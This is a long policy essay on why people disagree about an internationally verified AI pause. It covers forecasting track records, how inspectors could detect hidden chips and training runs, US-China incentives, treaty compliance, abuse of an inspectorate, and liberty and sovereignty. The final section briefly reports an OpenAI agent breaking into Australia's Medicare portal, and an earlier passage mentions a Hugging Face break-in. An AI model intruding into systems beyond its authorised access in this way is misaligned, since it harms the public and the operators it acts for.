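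Erdil could well want a pause sooner if he shared Kokotajlo's forecast, though the forecast would affect his view of when to pause more than whether a pause is needed. If his worry is that a premature pause would have too little support to last, a higher chance of an explosion doesn't remove it. But waiting for people to understand makes sense only if there is time to wait, and with Kokotajlo's dates there might not be. It is less clear that Kokotajlo would give up on a pause if he had Erdil's numbers, since many people would take burdensome precautions against a 10–20% chance of something they expected to end in disaster. How much of a burden they would accept depends partly on their values.

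### How past forecasts have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe in 2100, but some forecasts about capabilities have come due. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on general questions. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

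| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters especially. But across all resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50.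 Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

More recent forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered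 extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, and events moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

The forecasting record is mixed. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one-year forecasts for 2025 were mostly good, with the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. People who expected very fast progress have also underestimated it. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report three months later.

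### Does a good record make someone right about the danger?

There is a fair case that a good record of forecasting AI capabilities should lend weight to a forecaster's estimate of the danger. Two of the four parts of that estimate, when AI automates AI research and how fast progress then goes, are forecasts about capabilities. Someone who has been right about mathematics and coding probably understands something about what drives progress, so her view of the next three years deserves more weight. Kokotajlo can point to *AI 2027* as part of his record. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil looked back on a 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Cotra and admitted that some of his predictions had been too conservative, notably about mathematics. Anyone who dismissed the danger because powerful AI was many decades away now has a much weaker reason for doing so.

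The tournament had the opposite result. Participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. A more charitable reading is that the worried participants think AI becomes dangerous only after it passes some threshold, in which case they should expect some ordinary years before the terrible ones.

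The lack of correlation is also weak evidence. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them not about AI, and such a small and mixed set could easily fail to show a real link between forecasting AI well and judging its dangers well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term questions are hard to find.

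It seems reasonable to trust a good forecaster on the parts of the estimate that resemble what she got right. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is a reason to listen to her about when AI will automate AI research, but much less of a reason to believe her about whether the resulting systems would turn on people or whether anyone could stop them. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. If Kokotajlo's dates are right, that will be too late to help anyone decide whether to pause.

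## Disagreement about verification and the conduct of states

Someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and that a working regime would remove most of the danger, but still oppose the regime because it "would never work". This objection combines four questions: whether inspectors could detect violations, whether the main states would join, whether they would comply after joining, and whether anyone would abuse the regime's powers. Doubts about detection, joining and compliance lower q, the chance that the regime works. Doubts about abuse raise s, the chance of lasting abuse that the regime adds.

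All four questions are factual, but they need different evidence. Engineers can test a detector this year, but no one can test whether China would sign a treaty that hasn't been drafted. The answers also affect one another. If inspectors can see more, cheating is riskier and joining is more attractive, but the inspectors also have more power to abuse. Someone whose only objection to a treaty is that China won't sign should support it if China does.

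### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for strict limits regulate computing power, because it is the most visible ingredient of advanced AI. Training a leading model usually takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, in buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for them.

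Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips in known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. They expect monitoring and tracking to be feasible. If inspectors can't tell what a known data centre is doing, they can have it shut down, and if governments lose track of new chips, they can halt production at a handful of factories.

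*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking whether states comply. Three are technical. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, and external devices could record either the data passing between chips or measurements such as the power they use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These could start with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff. Many of the technical devices don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until there is a lot more research. They conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance, which is an engineering judgement based on the literature, 18 expert interviews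 and their own analysis.

Power readings show some promise for detecting AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that most ways of disguising a training run fail, and that the ones that help make the run slower or its learning less efficient. Long runs are also much harder to hide than short ones, because the detector gets a new chance every few minutes. But inspectors can only use this method on a building whose power they can measure.

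Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites recognize data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and give roughly these figures:

| Size of site | Power | What it looks like from outside | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
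| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is hiding sites, they can't rule out undetected ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

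These estimates are uncertain in both directions. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of open sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But there is little research on deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspectors before technical ones do, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

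*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because someone violating an agreement could spread one training run across many small sites. If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before it began. Each year without tracking therefore makes their job harder by adding to the stock of chips that someone may have hidden.

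Negotiators can also choose to ban only what they can check. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963 could be summed up by the number of on-site inspections each would accept. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed, and that summer they and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An AI treaty could similarly cover large training runs and ignore small ones, but this would be enough only if small runs stayed fairly harmless.

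### Smaller runs and better algorithms

They may not stay harmless for long. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said outsiders had typically overestimated the number of operations, and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

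This is a problem for rules that apply only above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Anthropic had described as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that such a rule could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. The international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed every model that Kaplan's statement covers, though two of the proposals with that limit would also require licences from 10²⁵.

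An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would need roughly nine and a half months to do 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 would need the same time to do 10²⁵. So someone with Anthropic's algorithms might be able to train a model near the frontier at a site only just large enough for satellites to detect reliably.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. One of these is Plan A in *AI 2040*. A summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), says that the plan would track 98.5% of chips and assumes that untrackable computing won't be feasible for ten years. If the missing 1.5% came from today's stock, it would be about 300,000 chips. But one reply to backslashN pointed out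 that Kaplan's figure covers "most" of the models, and the strongest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

There are other reasons to think limits on computing power could still work. A cheat would have to steal Anthropic's algorithms or discover equally good ones, and discovering them takes many experiments besides the final training run. Small experiments may also be a poor guide to which algorithms work at large scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little with small training runs and much more with large ones. In his made-up example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A secret team with few chips would get less out of such techniques and might not notice that they work.

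Verifying that nobody is improving algorithms is much harder. An idea can fit in an email, and the same experiment might make AI safer or more capable. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR found much of the evidence on the company's research speed ambiguous, and a rival government's inspectors would probably see less. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how they use their chips so that auditors can check how much goes to research on capabilities. They think the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors, but nobody has built such a system.

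Another option is to limit what models can do instead of how much computing they take. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that this measure doesn't capture the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and that developers could game it.

What inspectors can detect today is a question of present fact, and governments could narrow disputes about it by paying one team to hide a cluster of chips and another to find it. How soon small sites will be able to train dangerous models requires a forecast, and is probably the more important question for a treaty meant to last. Two engineers could agree on what inspectors can detect today and still disagree about the treaty because one expects its threshold to be useful for ten years and the other for two.

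### Whether Washington and Beijing would join

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She writes that Washington would fear losing its advantage if it slowed down alone, and that Beijing would have every reason to defect if it believed American labs were advancing in secret.

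The strength of this incentive depends on what each government wants. Suppose two states must each choose between racing and holding back. The table scores the outcomes for one state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under two views of what is at stake.

| Outcome | Winning matters most | The race is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
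| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

If winning matters most, the two states face what game theory calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. When both reason this way, both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

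If the race is the main danger, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Which one they end up with depends on trust. If we treat the scores as measuring how much each state values the outcomes, and not only how it ranks them, a state should hold back when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

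The two columns differ only in whether winning alone is better than holding back together. A government's answer depends partly on facts. If it expects the winner to lose control of its own AI, it has little reason to want to win. A Lawfare essay that argues the race is misguided describes the opposite expectation, that the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. The answer also depends on values, such as how bad it would be to live under a rival's power.

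mtslive, in *America First*, questions the bottom row of the table. The post argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone without China overtaking it. If so, Washington wouldn't need Beijing to join. How far ahead American companies are is a present fact, though how long a lead would survive a slowdown is a forecast. It also matters what the lead is in. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along other axes, because of constraints on their industry and because of Beijing's policies.

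The two governments' actions so far suggest that they would accept mild measures. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September don't oblige anyone to slow down. That month Trump also announced a new agency, AI Force, which *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes as his response to industry leaders' calls to slow the technology. The American public seems more willing to slow AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But the poll didn't show that they would accept a treaty with China, or Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

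Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and says that they haven't dramatically slowed innovation. These rules are good evidence that Beijing can make its companies obey an AI agreement, but much weaker evidence that it would let foreigners check their compliance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If he is right, China would reject a deal that froze today's American lead but might accept one that let it catch up, which Washington could then refuse.

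There are some signs of technical cooperation. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries could verify AI commitments. It says that the methods vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. The paper shows that experts from both countries can discuss the problem in detail, but they don't speak for their governments.

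A claim about whether states would join is a forecast of what a few leaders will decide, and their decisions depend on what happens first. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. A prediction that China and America would never sign a strict treaty could therefore look right until a disaster changed their leaders' minds. People who predict that they would sign may be assuming such a disaster without mentioning it.

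### Whether they would comply

Verification can deter states from cheating. Suppose a state that cares most about winning has signed an agreement not to race. It scores 3 if it complies, 4 if it races in secret without being detected, and 2 if the other state finds out and starts racing too. With these scores, cheating is unattractive if the chance of detection is above 50%. If a secret victory were worth 10, the chance would have to be above 87.5%, and if it were worth 50, above about 98%. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives about 90% as the rate at which nuclear safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a significant amount of material. People who agree about how good inspectors are can therefore still disagree about whether that is good enough.

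The calculation assumes that detection comes in time. If cheating could produce a decisive lead in three months, inspectors who always found the cluster after six would not deter it. But critics can take such worries too far. Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear arms control in *Trust, but P(verify)* to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

A state can also leave a deal openly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. Better detectors wouldn't stop a government that announces its withdrawal, has kept all its chips and can restart training the next morning. To reduce this risk, the post suggests planning for what happens to computing power if a deal collapses.

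The broadest evidence on whether treaties work is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Hoffman explained on the Democracy Without Borders website that his team searched 11 databases, examined 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them statistically, he said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. The treaties covered six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research*.

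Hoffman and colleagues concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in the other fields more effective.

This is a reason to start with a low q for an AI treaty that relies on promises, and a somewhat higher one for a treaty with real penalties. It is weaker evidence about a verified halt, because statistical studies work best when researchers can compare many countries that have signed with many that haven't. There is no such comparison for a bargain between two rivals, or for a disaster that didn't happen. States also choose which treaties to sign and how strict to make them, so treaties with enforcement may have done better partly because their members were more serious to begin with.

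Arms control offers closer comparisons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and kept watch outside a missile factory until 2001. The treaty shows that states that deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections and get rid of weapons they value. But the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

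AI chips resemble those missiles in that few factories make them and inspectors can count them. But the missiles had no civilian use, so giving them up cost the two economies almost nothing, while the chips that train a forbidden model can also run a hospital's software. Better algorithms also let the same chips produce more capable models every year, whereas a missile's range doesn't grow in storage.

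The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, is the best-known failure. It banned a class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

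Research on algorithms is more like biological research than missile development, because it needs little space and its legitimate and forbidden forms look much the same. The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is therefore a bad sign for a treaty that bans AI research without checking compliance. It is less relevant to a treaty that counts chips, because the Soviet programme never had to get past inspectors. Whether verification makes states comply is a causal question, and there are too few historical cases to answer it with confidence. Forecasts of whether China and America would comply with a particular AI treaty depend on the answer.

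### Whether anyone would abuse the regime

Estimating s requires comparing the regime with what would happen without it, which people often forget to do. An inspectorate could become oppressive, but so could a company or government that wins an unregulated race. Someone who thinks a race is very likely to end with a few people holding unchecked power might put s at zero or below. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes part of this case, arguing that more transparency during a slowdown would help reduce the concentration of power.

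How much surveillance a regime needs is the easiest part to study. Hodak's claim that a ban on training would require an exhaustive surveillance state is more plausible at low thresholds than at high ones. Inspectors who look only for sites with 10,000 or more H100s have perhaps 1,300 data centres to consider. At 100 H100s there are up to 30,000, and their electricity use doesn't distinguish them from millions of ordinary businesses. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. If better algorithms force the threshold down, the regime will have to watch more people for the same effect, so Kaplan's disclosure is relevant to s as well as to q.

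Baker and colleagues favour developing verification but warn that it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They are particularly wary of devices that could switch chips off as well as monitor them. They also note that anyone who developed better lie detectors for staff interviews could misuse the technology.

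Before a verification regime exists, the best evidence of whether it would be abused is its design. Abuse would be less likely if the inspectors could only report violations and had no force of their own, if members could dismiss the director, and if the inspectors' powers expired unless members renewed them. It would be more likely if one state supplied most of the staff, or if the body could keep the data it collected and use it for other purposes. Once the regime is running, the evidence would also include whether its powers keep growing beyond the original treaty, whether it obeys rulings against it, and whether states face more inspections after criticizing it.

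Existing bodies offer some evidence of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 without becoming a tyranny. But in the 1990s American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping, and in 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which succeeded. Governments can also misuse international rules at home. Several have cited the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering and terrorist financing when restricting charities and critics.

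None of these cases comes close to a lasting worldwide abuse of power. That is mildly reassuring, but the bodies involved were weak. The atomic agency has no police and can do little more than report a violator to the Security Council. Its good behavior is weak evidence that a body able to shut down data centres in a great power would also behave well. Governments rarely create strong international bodies, so there are hardly any to study. Successful abuse might also stay secret, and a regime could be harmless for twenty years before someone captured it.

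People therefore have to rely on general views about power. Pessimists point out that emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Optimists reply that every member would guard its own sovereignty, and that the great powers would be hard to oppress. The dispute over s combines these causal claims about institutions with a forecast decades ahead. One person can reasonably say 1% and another 10% after looking at the same few cases, and that difference is enough to turn someone like Ann against the regime.

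## How much liberty and national self-determination should count

Two people who agree about how likely inspectors are to abuse their powers may still disagree about an AI regime because one cares more about liberty. They may also have different liberties in mind. Some people object to limits on what anyone may build or run. Others, like Hodak, object to the surveillance that would enforce those limits. A third group dislikes the power a strong regime would hold over everyone, even if nobody misused it.

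### Limits, surveillance and unchecked power

The threshold determines who would feel the limits. A ban on the largest training runs would directly bind a few companies, while a rule that reached clusters of 16 chips would also bind universities and small firms. K in the rule combines a factual estimate of how many people would lose some freedom, and for how long, with a value judgement about how much that loss matters. For example, one person may think that running any program on your own computer is close to free speech, while another may think it is more like keeping explosives in the garage.

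In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, uses the term "basic liberties" for choices that are important for flourishing in a particular society, such as associating with others or moving house. He thinks the list varies with technology and culture. Each person must also be able to exercise a basic liberty while everyone else exercises theirs. A large training run that might kill other people fails this condition, but someone could defend a harmless one as a kind of inquiry. So which liberties count depends partly on how dangerous AI is.

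Someone who objects to surveillance may mainly fear that the watchers will abuse the information, which affects s. Or she may think that being watched is bad in itself. To find out which, one can ask her to imagine inspectors who see everything in a data centre but can use what they see only to find forbidden training runs. If she still objects, she counts surveillance itself as a loss, which is certain however well the inspectors behave and so adds to K.

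The objection to unchecked power is less familiar, and Pettit has done a lot to develop it. On his account, one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One agent dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets her speak freely at election time. She can speak only because the employer is willing to let her, so Pettit thinks she has latitude but not liberty. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he described the Roman image of a slave whose master is kind, and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still considered the slave unfree, because he had a master. Pettit calls the freedom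 the slave lacks non-domination.

By this standard, a world inspectorate that could close any data centre at will would, from its first day, dominate the people who depend on data centres, even if it never closed one unfairly. The term s × T covers only expected abuse, so this loss, which is certain if the regime has unchecked power, belongs in K. Suppose someone shares Ann's numbers but is sure nobody will ever abuse the regime, so her s is zero. If she counts living under unchecked power as a loss of 5, her K rises from 1 to 6 and she opposes the regime by 6 to 5. Fifty years of good behavior by the inspectors wouldn't change her mind, because she already expects no abuse.

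Evidence that the inspectors' power was checked might answer the objection that it is arbitrary. Pettit points out that his tradition uses "arbitrary" to mean unchecked, which is a description that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Lawyers can study whether a court could overrule the inspectors or whether members could dismiss their director. Pettit's "eyeball test" asks whether people can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere, so it doesn't require perfect security. Social norms sometimes provide enough protection without a law, but a director's good character would not, because even a slave with a kind master is subject to the master's unchecked power.

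People can reject this way of thinking about freedom without disputing any facts. Pettit was replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or ranking below another person in a hierarchy. In Kolodny's account, only individual people can subordinate or be subordinated, so an agency can't subordinate anyone, though presumably the people who run it could. Someone who agrees with Kolodny might object much more to a company founder with personal control of a powerful AI than to an inspectorate whose staff changes every few years.

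### Belrose's argument about tyranny

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that even a pause that states managed to impose worldwide would do more harm than good. Her argument has four premises:

1. A global pause would need something like a global government to enforce it. This is a causal claim, so it is factual.
2. Such a government would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. This is a forecast, and also factual.
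3. Permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe. This is mainly evaluative.
4. The added risk is unacceptable. This is partly factual, because it depends on how much risk the pause would remove, and partly evaluative, because it depends on how bad each outcome would be.

The first premise is doubtful for some pauses. American and Soviet inspectors checked the destruction of missiles without a world government, and two countries that held most of the chips might be able to do something similar. The premise is more plausible for a pause that has to reach small clusters in every country.

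The third premise almost follows from the definition of catastrophe, provided the tyranny is harsh and permanent. But it doesn't follow that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Some people think billions of lives under a tyrant would be far better than no lives, while Carol thinks lasting abuse would be ten times as bad as the catastrophe.

If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, then T equals L, and the dispute becomes almost entirely factual. Leaving aside the certain costs, the regime is worth having when q × d is greater than s, and both sides are probabilities. Ann could accept Belrose's third premise, raise her T from 50 to 100, and still support the regime by 5 to 2. She would oppose it only if she put the added chance of tyranny above 4%.

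Belrose gave no figure for that chance, saying she didn't have time to discuss it, and referred readers to two other participants, Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope. Much of the rest of her case was that a pause would make AI less safe. If so, d is negative, and any added chance of tyranny is another reason against the pause. So although her argument is about tyranny, she and a supporter like Ann may disagree mostly about whether a pause would make AI safer. She also put the burden of proof on supporters because governments don't pause most new technologies. This is a value judgement about how to treat doubtful cases, and it could decide a close one.

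The usual reply to Belrose is that unregulated AI may concentrate power too. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, made this point to the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that advanced AI could tip the balance in favour of a few companies, countries or individuals, and urged governments not to cede national sovereignty to companies or their models. Belrose also worries about concentrated power, and opposed a pause partly because one or a handful of AIs might suddenly gain immense power when it ended.

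Bengio's point weakens Belrose's second premise, because s can be negative. If an unregulated race has a 10% chance of ending in tyranny and a regulated world has a 4% chance, then s is minus six percentage points, and people who fear tyranny have a reason to want the regime. But the reply doesn't show that these numbers are right. The companies and states that lead the race might also capture the regime, which would add to their power. A world body might be harder to escape than a company with rivals, which would make its abuses worse. Some people also think that creating a tyranny is worse than failing to prevent one, so a lower total risk won't satisfy them. The reply also doesn't address objections to the limits or the surveillance themselves.

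### Self-determination as a means and as an end

Someone who isn't worried about tyranny may still object that a global regime would take decisions away from nations. She may value self-determination as a means, because she thinks nations govern themselves better than outsiders would. National officials know local conditions, and countries that try different rules can learn from one another's mistakes, whereas a bad worldwide rule does harm everywhere at once. These are causal claims, so she should give up the objection if a world body turns out to make better AI rules.

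Or she may value self-determination as an end. She then thinks a people has the right to decide its own affairs even if it decides badly, much as an adult has the right to choose a career that doesn't suit her, so it's irrelevant to her whether the world body makes better rules.

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) imagines a benevolent colonial government whose laws protect its subjects from one another very well. He still thinks the government dominates them, because it treats them well only out of good will and nothing forces it to continue. A foreign agency that wrote excellent AI rules for a country would face the same objection if the country's people had no control over the agency.

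Under Pettit's ideal, states shouldn't dominate their own members, and no people should be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. Both requirements limit what a government can claim. In his 2026 paper, Pettit is also willing to assume that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals in it. A dictator who turns inspectors away in the name of self-determination is therefore claiming for his state a freedom that he denies his subjects. The right to decide your own affairs also doesn't obviously cover a training run that might harm the rest of the world. How much danger AI developed in one country poses to others is a factual question, so people who value self-determination equally can disagree about whether AI is a national matter.

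### The American rejection of global governance

The best-known appeal to national sovereignty in this dispute came at the same Security Council meeting, on 24 September 2025. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He made causal claims similar to Belrose's, saying that broad over-regulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes people more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also said that the way to a good future lies in the freedom of citizens and the "independence and sovereignty of nations", which suggests that he values self-determination for its own sake too.

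The United States also mixed factual and value claims in a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. It called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". Proof that UN control worked well would refute the first claim, but it wouldn't address the demand to respect sovereignty.

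American officials have repeated the rejection since then. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told other countries that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology to benefit their people, and charting their own national destiny. He thought it unrealistic for any country to make all of that technology itself, and offered American help. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, measured by a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that AI would be bigger than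 the industrial revolution, that he wouldn't stifle it, and that the Justice Department would keep watch on it.

In a partial change four days later, Washington and Beijing announced their channel for AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But within a week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

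The American government accepts some standing arrangements between states. The incident channel is a very mild international AI regime that requires neither government to obey anyone else. But Washington has rejected a body that could overrule it. A believer in self-determination would make the same distinction, but so would a government that simply wanted to keep its lead, and Washington's actions so far don't show which reason matters more.

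### States without frontier AI

Several governments at the 2025 meeting also appealed to sovereignty, but they wanted more global governance. According to the summary in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, asked for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies can do with their power over everyone else. He recalled that earlier inventions had brought Africans slavery and conquest. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and refused to let the continent become a "lab rat" for testing AI. Pakistan's defence minister wanted AI governance to rest on the legitimacy of the United Nations.

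One of these governments' complaints is that they bear risks they didn't choose. Something like this happened to Australia. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australians had no vote on how an American company tested its agents, and their government could do little about an intrusion it didn't know of.

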